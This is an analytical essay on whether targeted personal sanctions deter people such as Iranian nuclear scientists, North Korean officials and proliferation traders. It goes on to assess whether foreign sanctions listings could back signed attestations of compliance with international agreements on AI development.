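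Wallensteen and Grusell also found that the people the UN listed had become less senior over time. They considered this a mistake, since a junior official has little say over the policy the Council wants to change. The criticism applies to the UN's Iran list as a tool of coercion. Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, the 30-year-old production manager listed in 2008, could not have suspended uranium enrichment. But listing junior people may be more useful for deterrence, because a graduate can more easily imagine himself in Mohajerani's place than in a general's.

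Interviews give a better idea of how a listing feels. The researcher Cosgrove interviewed two men listed by the UN over the wars in Sierra Leone and Liberia. Golley, a lawyer from Sierra Leone, said the stigma had badly damaged his professional standing, but he did not report changing his political loyalties. Carbah, a former Liberian minister, said his listing had proved his loyalty to his own leaders by removing any suspicion that he was close to hostile foreign powers. He saw it as punishment of his government rather than of himself. An official in Tehran or Pyongyang could easily see his own listing as Carbah did.

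Portela and Van Laer's evidence is limited because they interviewed only five or six people in each of Côte d'Ivoire and Zimbabwe, mainly politicians who had lost power. They chose politicians partly because security chiefs and arms dealers would have been almost impossible to reach. They also acknowledge that people who agree to talk may be those with a grievance or little influence. Researchers would struggle to conduct similar interviews with weapons scientists.

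Stigma also has a poor statistical record. Elliott, whose work Biersteker and van Bergeijk review, found that UN sanctions seldom had a visible psychological effect on their targets, and were never effective when they did. This gives little support to the American officials who hoped in 2019 to make 14 Iranians "radioactive internationally". Biersteker and van Bergeijk also distinguish shame from isolation. Some people whom the UN listed for financing terrorism felt no shame, because they believed in their cause, but their neighbours shunned them anyway. An SPND scientist may not face even that isolation, because his neighbours may well admire him.

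The closest thing to a controlled test involved banks and other financial firms. Before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman posed as customers seeking access to the global financial system, including Russian officials first sanctioned in 2012. Sanctions were about twice as effective at shutting the officials out after the invasion as before, according to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023).

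The officials in this experiment had been on a list for a decade, so the change most likely came from firms becoming more afraid of serving them, an effect that the country studies cannot isolate. How much a person loses by being listed can therefore double or halve while the listing stays the same. The experiment measured how firms behaved, but not whether any real official behaved differently.

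*Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites*, a theoretical paper by Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, offers one reason why sanctioned officials might be promoted. It models a ruler who decides how much power to give his elite, knowing that its members could fight for him, walk away or stage a coup. Sanctions on those members can lead him to give them more power or less, depending on how far he trusts them. The promotions in Iran and North Korea fit the first outcome, but the model shows only that such an effect is possible.

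### The six cases side by side

| Case | Stake abroad | Attitude of the home state | Delay between act and listing | Ease of removal | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN list of Iranians | Little on record for the scientists | Promoted several of them | Over three years for Abbasi-Davani's work on the Amad Plan | 20 of 43 came off in 2016 through a deal between governments | Abbasi-Davani led the atomic energy agency and said in 2025 that he would work on a bomb if asked |
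| Khan's network | Large for the traders, unclear for Khan | Pakistan pardoned Khan but confined him; other countries detained or tried several associates | About five years after the network collapsed | Tahir and Zain came off, with no public reason | Mostly unknown; the network was already defunct |
| UN list of North Koreans | Little for officials; bank accounts and suppliers for representatives | Promotes officials and replaces representatives | Years for most careers, though names often followed a test within weeks | Any committee member can block it | Several officials rose; some representatives left their posts |
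| SPND staff listed by the US in 2019 | Small for most; university ties for a few | Employs them | Over 15 years for Amad work, none for current SPND jobs | "A very, very high bar" | At least one moved to another SPND post; Israel killed four of the 14 in June 2025 |
| Listed people who travelled | Official business with friendly governments | Sent them | No single act to count from | Permission for one trip was much easier to get than removal | Kept travelling |
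| Mahmoudian | A French subsidiary and European suppliers | No known part in his case | About a year after Fordow became public | Won in court, but stayed listed for almost three and a half years | Sued for damages and received €71,000 |

The column on removal may be the most awkward for anyone who wants sanctions to change behaviour, since it contains no public example of a person who came off the list because they were known to have stopped the work. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions work only if the governments imposing them are clearly committed to lifting them and open about the conditions. The 20 Iranians came off because their government had made a deal, and Mahmoudian because the Council had no evidence. Tahir may have earned his removal by changing his conduct, but the US government has never said so.

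Delay mattered too, though its effect is harder to judge. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that about 40% of the sanctions that succeed in changing a country's behaviour do so in the first year, and that sanctions hurt most when the target does not expect them. They attribute this to the time an economy needs to find new suppliers and customers. A trader with a foreign bank account can adjust much faster. Khan's associates had five years to move money or put property in a relative's name, although nobody has shown that they did.

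### Do the penalties hurt traders more than officials?

The table suggests that sanctions hurt people more when they have more to lose from being cut off. While Mahmoudian's company was listed, it lost much of its market share and its French subsidiary lost its bank. Ri Hong-sop, by contrast, appeared beside Kim Jong Un and a warhead after he was listed. Evidence from sanctions on whole countries points the same way. According to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, these succeed about a third of the time, but almost half the time when the target's trade with the countries imposing them exceeds 10% of its economy.

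Li Fangwei, the Chinese supplier of Iran's missile program, does not fit this pattern. His family was still exporting military goods nine years after the United States listed and indicted him, even though his dependence on foreign customers and his associates' business in New York should have made him an ideal target. Some North Korean representatives also fared well after being sanctioned, including Jo Chol Song, the banker who seems to have been promoted.

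Russia's richest businessmen also don't fit the pattern well, since many had far more property in the West than any centrifuge dealer. Gelfand (2026), in *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia’s Oligarchs*, an article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research that used an algorithm to match sanctioned people to the companies they really controlled, including those that did not carry their names. The researchers found that the companies survived through "regulatory arbitrage", exploiting differences between countries' rules. Oligarchs have lawyers and a choice of companies that a man buying valves for a missile plant does not, so these findings may not apply to smaller traders. Still, a person with a lot of property abroad is evidently not easy to constrain if he can move it.

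Some scientists are exceptions too. Ali Bakouei, the SPND physicist who organised conferences in Minsk, had a career abroad, but mostly in countries that do not enforce the American sanctions. Li likewise worked from a city in China, whose government left him alone for years.

Occupation is therefore only a rough guide to how much a person needs from abroad and whether the people who provide it will obey the sanctions. A trader whose bank is in a country that ignores the list may be as safe as an official. Mahmoudian was vulnerable on both counts, because his European partners had to comply. The experiment with Russian officials supports this explanation, because the same people had more trouble getting service once financial firms grew more cautious.

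Losing money to sanctions also doesn't necessarily make people change sides. Ynet's *The carrot, stick and war* describes the case of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of one of Russia's largest lenders, who publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine in April 2022. The Russian government's harsh treatment of the few who spoke out frightened other rich Russians into silence. They had a great deal to lose in the West, but their own government could ruin them at home. Biersteker and van Bergeijk similarly argue that officials who fear for their lives if they comply with sanctions will gamble on almost any alternative.

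Even when a penalty ends one trader's career, a replacement may continue the trade, as North Korea's new representatives did. Counting the traders whose careers ended would then overstate the effect on the weapons program, but counting only missiles would leave out the extra cost and delay.

Six cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered. Most of the people with few interests abroad also had a government that protected them, so we can't tell which of the two kept them at work. A better test would compare traders with similar foreign business, some protected by their governments and some not. Khan's network, which had members in Malaysia, Germany, Turkey and Pakistan, might have allowed that comparison, but arrests and trials had broken it up before the listings.

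### Counting the people who were never listed

Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, because a target who finds the threat credible may give way before sanctions are imposed. Listed people are disproportionately those who did not give way when threatened, so a study limited to them will miss the cases in which a threat worked.

An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose 100 physicists consider joining a weapons laboratory, and 60 stay away for fear of sanctions. The other 40 join, a foreign government lists them all, and four then quit. A study of listed people would report a success rate of 10%, although sanctions had kept out or driven out 64 of the 100. Now suppose the threat deterred nobody, so all 100 joined and were listed, and ten then quit. The study would again report 10%, so the rate among listed people can't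 show whether the threat of sanctions deterred others from joining.

This uncertainty is not evidence that the unseen successes exist. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write that sanctions on nuclear programs have deterred other countries from starting their own, but they name no such country. A government may decide against nuclear weapons because an ally protects it, the program would cost too much, or it fears an attack. To credit sanctions, a researcher would need evidence that they influenced the decision, such as cabinet minutes.

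Researchers could identify people who had reason to expect a listing, then examine what they did beforehand. The Financial Markets Group's *Patterns in sanctions on Russian individuals* takes the first step for Russian businesspeople. It reports that closeness to the government was the strongest predictor of being sanctioned after the 2022 invasion, followed by involvement in strategic industries and great wealth. Those who had emigrated before the invasion were less likely to be listed. Public opposition to the war had no statistically significant effect.

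That last result is bad for deterrence if potential targets know about it, because a businessman who risked his fortune at home by speaking out could not count on staying off a Western list. However, few people spoke out, and a small number of cases can hide a real effect. Emigrating seems to have been a safer way to avoid being listed, but only if it happened before the event that prompted the sanctions.

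A similar study of Iranian physicists could use each person's university, research field and links to SPND to estimate his risk of being listed, then check whether those at high risk changed jobs or moved abroad more often after March 2019 than those at low risk. Studying suppliers instead would largely avoid distortion from the assassinations, because Israel's known killings have concentrated on scientists and commanders. Company registers show when a director resigns or a firm drops a product, and a fall in the number of firms willing to sell to Iran after a competitor's listing would be evidence of deterrence. Researchers would still have to check that the business had not moved to a company in a relative's name.

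## Whether personal sanctions could back AI compliance attestations

An attestation is a signed personal statement that an organisation has complied with a rule, for which others can hold the signer responsible. Sanctions look like a natural way to back attestations about AI, because someone who signs a false statement knows what she has done, and governments could tell her in advance what sanctions would follow. An Iranian graduate thinking of joining SPND, by contrast, could only guess whether the United States would ever list him.

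The proposal is roughly that several governments would agree to limit how AI developers train and test new models. Every six months, a named officer at each developer would sign a statement that the company's training runs, use of computing power and safety tests had kept to the agreement. If inspectors found that she had knowingly signed a false statement, the other governments would sanction her by freezing her property and refusing her entry.

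Ordinary law can deter false attestations where the signer's own government wants the truth. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports personally, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Being put on a foreign sanctions list is a much milder penalty, so it would be useful mainly against signers whom no court at home will try, perhaps because their government wanted them to lie.

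### Who has proposed the parts

The closest proposal to the full scheme is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants to halt development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

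Article XII of the draft includes "asset restrictions" and "visa bans" among the measures that governments should normally try before turning to sabotage or military force. Article IX would have each government penalise its own researchers for banned work, and Article X would protect people who report falsified declarations. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But the articles on research, disputes and enforcement don't require any named person to sign a declaration. The asset restrictions and visa bans are a response to dangerous AI development, and a false statement alone would not trigger them.

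In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They warn that interviews may fail if staff can lie undetected, and that whistleblower programs depend on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty. The threat of a sanctions listing is meant to deter such lies.

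The pacing proposals of 2026 rely more on independent evaluators inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees to verify its commitments. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for American legislation, none of which is a personal attestation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models.

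Company leaders signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Six AI companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The leaders were promising what their companies would do, whereas an attestation describes what a company has already done. It is much easier to show that a statement about last month's training runs was false than that a promise was insincere.

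### Whether current law penalises the company or the person

California's *SB 53* (2025) already bans some of the lies that an attestation scheme would cover. Developers of the most powerful models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from those models. Those with annual revenues above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The law does not cover compliance with an international agreement.

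The penalty under California's SB 53 falls on the company. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. The law doesn't require any officer to sign anything, and it doesn't penalize an employee who drafts a false statement. It defines a developer as "a person", a legal term that also covers companies, and very few individuals have revenues of $500 million, the threshold for the penalty.

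The best argument for making someone personally responsible is that the fine is small. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and an executive who expects to gain the company more than $1 million by misleading the state has little reason to worry about it. A travel ban would be harder for her to pass on to others.

The draft treaty, SB 53 and the White House accord each contain part of the scheme, but none makes personally signing a false attestation grounds for being put on another country's sanctions list.

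### A statement that can be false

A listing scheme would need attestations specific enough for inspectors to disprove if false, such as "No training run at our sites between January and June used more than 10^24 operations." A statement like "We managed our risks responsibly" would be too vague, because almost any conduct could fit it.

Even the narrow version needs rules for what computing power counts toward the limit. Otherwise, an officer could truthfully sign for a training run that stopped just below the limit, then let her colleagues resume it under another name. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material changes along with that used in the original run.

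The statement should also cover only what the signer can know. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking the uses of AI chips that a developer has declared and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The head of training can vouch for the data centers she runs but not for a secret military site, and punishing her because such a site exists would be punishing her for her government's conduct. She may also have signed a false statement in good faith because a subordinate gave her false figures. The exemption in California's law would protect her if her belief was reasonable, and an international scheme would need something similar.

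### Evidence that others can see

Whoever sanctions the signer of an attestation has to show that the statement was false and that the signer knew it. Records made at the time would help prove both. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish with redactions, but only for five years, so those versions might be gone before a longer investigation could use them.

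Technical evidence may be hard to get. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to evade monitoring that relies on chips and attached devices until the technology improves substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical inspections of data centers can often replace immature technology. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the inspection would first need consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block it.

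Inspectors can establish what the chips did, but may learn little about what an officer knew when she signed an attestation. For that, investigators would need her messages, notes of meetings or colleagues who would talk. Embedded evaluators might see some of this evidence. Interviews are less promising because Article IX lets a researcher's home state oversee them to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. An officer who had lied on her government's orders would be unlikely to admit it in front of one of its officials. Foreign intelligence might provide the missing evidence, but a government that refused to show it to a court could lose a challenge to the sanctions, as the EU did over Fulmen.

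### Someone to list her, and someone to enforce it

The UN Security Council is a poor choice to list people for these sanctions, because the United States and China lead the world in AI and both have vetoes there. Neither country would readily let the Council list an officer who had lied for that country.

The United States could act alone, but Executive Order 13382 applies only to weapons proliferation, so Washington would probably need a new order to sanction people for false statements about AI. It would also have little reason to use that order on behalf of foreigners deceived by an American company, so other governments would have to sanction the Americans who signed the statements. The EU could do so if all its members agreed and its judges accepted the evidence.

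An AI agreement could work like snapback. If a technical body reported that a signer had knowingly lied, the other governments would have to add her to the sanctions list unless they voted within 30 days not to. No single government could then block a listing, although it could still refuse to enforce one, as Russia and China have done with the restored sanctions on Iran. By contrast, the draft treaty's Executive Council could "call for sanctions" after finding a violation, but the article does not oblige anyone to impose them.

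A travel ban covering twenty countries may not worry the signer much if a large AI company in a country outside the scheme would hire her.

### A way off the list

An officer who has signed a false statement needs a reason to correct it. If she faces the same penalty whether she confesses or keeps quiet, she will probably keep quiet and sign another false statement six months later.

The scheme could promise not to sanction anyone who corrects a false attestation before inspectors discover it, and to lift sanctions on signers who come forward later and help the investigation. The delay before sanctions are lifted would discourage officers from planning to lie and cooperate only if caught. These rules should be public, whereas the US government did not publish its reasons for removing Khan's middleman Tahir from its sanctions list.

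The draft treaty already has much of what this would require. Article X provides for confidential, optionally anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Its definition of a whistleblower seems broad enough to include an officer who reports her own false declaration, although the drafters were probably thinking of colleagues who report her.

### A worked example with invented figures

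The figures in this example are invented, and the units of loss have no meaning outside it. A government orders one of its officers to sign a false statement. If she refuses, there is a 90% chance that the government will end her career, a loss of 5 units. Her expected loss from refusing is therefore 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

If she signs, there is a 20% chance that five years later foreign governments will discover the lie and list her. Like most people, she discounts future losses. At her rate of 10% a year, a loss five years away feels only 62% as large as an immediate one (1 ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ 0.62). If L is her loss from being listed, the expected loss from signing is 0.2 × 0.62 × L, or about 0.124L.

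She will refuse only if 0.124L is greater than 4.5, so L must be greater than about 36. The listing therefore has to hurt her more than seven times as much as losing her career at home would.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Change to the example | The listing deters her if it costs more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 36 |
| The listing would come after one year instead of five | 25 |
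| The chance of being listed is 50% instead of 20% | 14 |
| Both of these changes | 10 |
| An offer of asylum reduces the cost of refusing from 5 to 2 | 14 |
| The government gives no order, and there is a 50% chance that her employer will punish a refusal, at a cost of 1 | 4 |
| The government would imprison her, at a cost of 50 | 362 |

In this example, raising the chance of catching her helps more than listing her faster, and offering her asylum helps as much as raising that chance. Asylum also has precedents. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

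Gaps in enforcement can make the threat too weak to deter. Suppose the officer would lose 40 if every foreign country shut her out, just enough to make her refuse to sign in the original example. If half of what she values abroad is in countries that ignore the list, she loses only 20, and she signs.

Because she can correct the record, she could also sign as ordered and then secretly report the lie. Suppose there is a 5% chance that her government finds out and imprisons her, a loss of 50, and that reporting fully protects her from being listed. Her expected loss from reporting is then 2.5. She would rather report than stay silent if being listed would mean a loss of more than about 20, well below the 36 needed to make her refuse to sign. A confidential channel could therefore expose some lies that the threat of a listing could not prevent, if she trusts it to keep her name secret.

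The example assumes the officer cares only about her own losses. A real officer might refuse to sign because she thinks the agreement protects everyone, or sign because she thinks her country needs to cheat. Her decision would also depend on how likely she thinks she is to be listed, and few people could say whether their chance was 20% or 2%.

### What AI staff have to lose

AI researchers often study, publish, invest and work abroad, so many of them depend on countries that might enforce sanctions against them. A scientist who trained in one country, works in another and holds shares in a third would lose far more from sanctions than a North Korean missile official would.

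AI companies also depend on a small number of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. A government that made one of these people sign a false attestation would risk losing her access to foreign conferences and collaborators, and it could not easily replace her. That gives it some reason to protect her from having to sign.

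Requiring a signature may have useful effects even if no government ever sanctions a signatory. An officer who could lose her freedom to work abroad will want to know what she is signing. She may ask each team leader to confirm the figures in writing, which would later help investigators establish who knew what. If her boss presses her to sign, she can also answer that signing would put her whole career at risk.

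These arguments are strongest when a company wants to cheat and its government is indifferent. The company can threaten to fire the employee attesting to compliance, but she can probably find another job, and in the worked example a fairly mild listing was enough to deter her. If the government wanted to enforce the agreement, it could prosecute her itself, so the foreign listing would add little.

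### State orders and retaliation

A government that wants to break the agreement can order an officer to sign a false attestation, and it has more power over that officer than foreign governments do. It can imprison an officer who refuses and promote one who obeys, just as Iran and North Korea promoted officials after they were sanctioned. If it already keeps its leading AI researchers at home to protect secrets, a travel ban doesn't restrict them any further.

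A government can also choose someone else to sign. A compliance manager who has no foreign property and no wish to travel would be almost immune to sanctions, and she might know so little about the training runs that nobody could prove she lied. The agreement could require several signers at each company, including whoever actually runs the training. This would make it harder to put forward someone with nothing to lose, but a determined government could still get around the rule by changing people's job titles.

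Retaliation is likely. If the United States listed the head of training at a Chinese developer, China could list an American in the same job. A 2021 Chinese law allows the government to refuse visas to foreigners and freeze their property in response to foreign sanctions. Each side might then hesitate to list anyone, particularly the side whose companies had more staff travelling to the other country. Companies would also press their governments not to start such an exchange.

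The draft treaty would not clearly prevent governments from retaliating against personal sanctions. In Article XII, governments promise not to retaliate against "Protective Actions", which include measures such as cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft treats visa bans and asset restrictions as steps that come before Protective Actions, so the promise does not seem to apply to them. A government could therefore be free to retaliate against a visa ban but not against an air strike. Extending the promise to sanctions listings that follow an agreed finding could fix this.

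### Honest people who refuse to sign

The threat of a listing also frightens honest people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest signer has a 2% chance of being wrongly listed five years later. If she would lose 40 from a listing, her expected loss from signing a true statement is about 0.5. If she would lose only 2, because she has few interests abroad, it is about 0.02. The internationally connected scientists whom the scheme can best deter from lying would therefore have the most reason to turn down the job of signer.

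Publishing the signatures would also give hostile governments a list of the people who run each country's most advanced AI projects. Some signers might object for fear of being killed, as Iranian scientists have been. A technical body could keep the names confidential and publish a name only when governments sanction that signer.

Refusals by honest officers would also make the scheme less informative. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear agreements. A missing signature could serve as a similar warning, but only if honest officers nearly always sign. Suppose 40 developers in one country have to submit statements every six months and two are cheating. If the officers at both refuse to sign, and eight honest officers refuse out of fear, inspectors have ten refusals to investigate each time, or 20 a year. Investigating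 them all would use up the country's annual allowance of challenge inspections under the draft treaty, and 16 of the 20 inspections would find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors can qualify their opinions when they cannot verify part of a company's accounts. An AI officer could likewise sign for the training runs she had checked and name the sites or figures she could not confirm. She would take responsibility for less, but inspectors would know where to look first.
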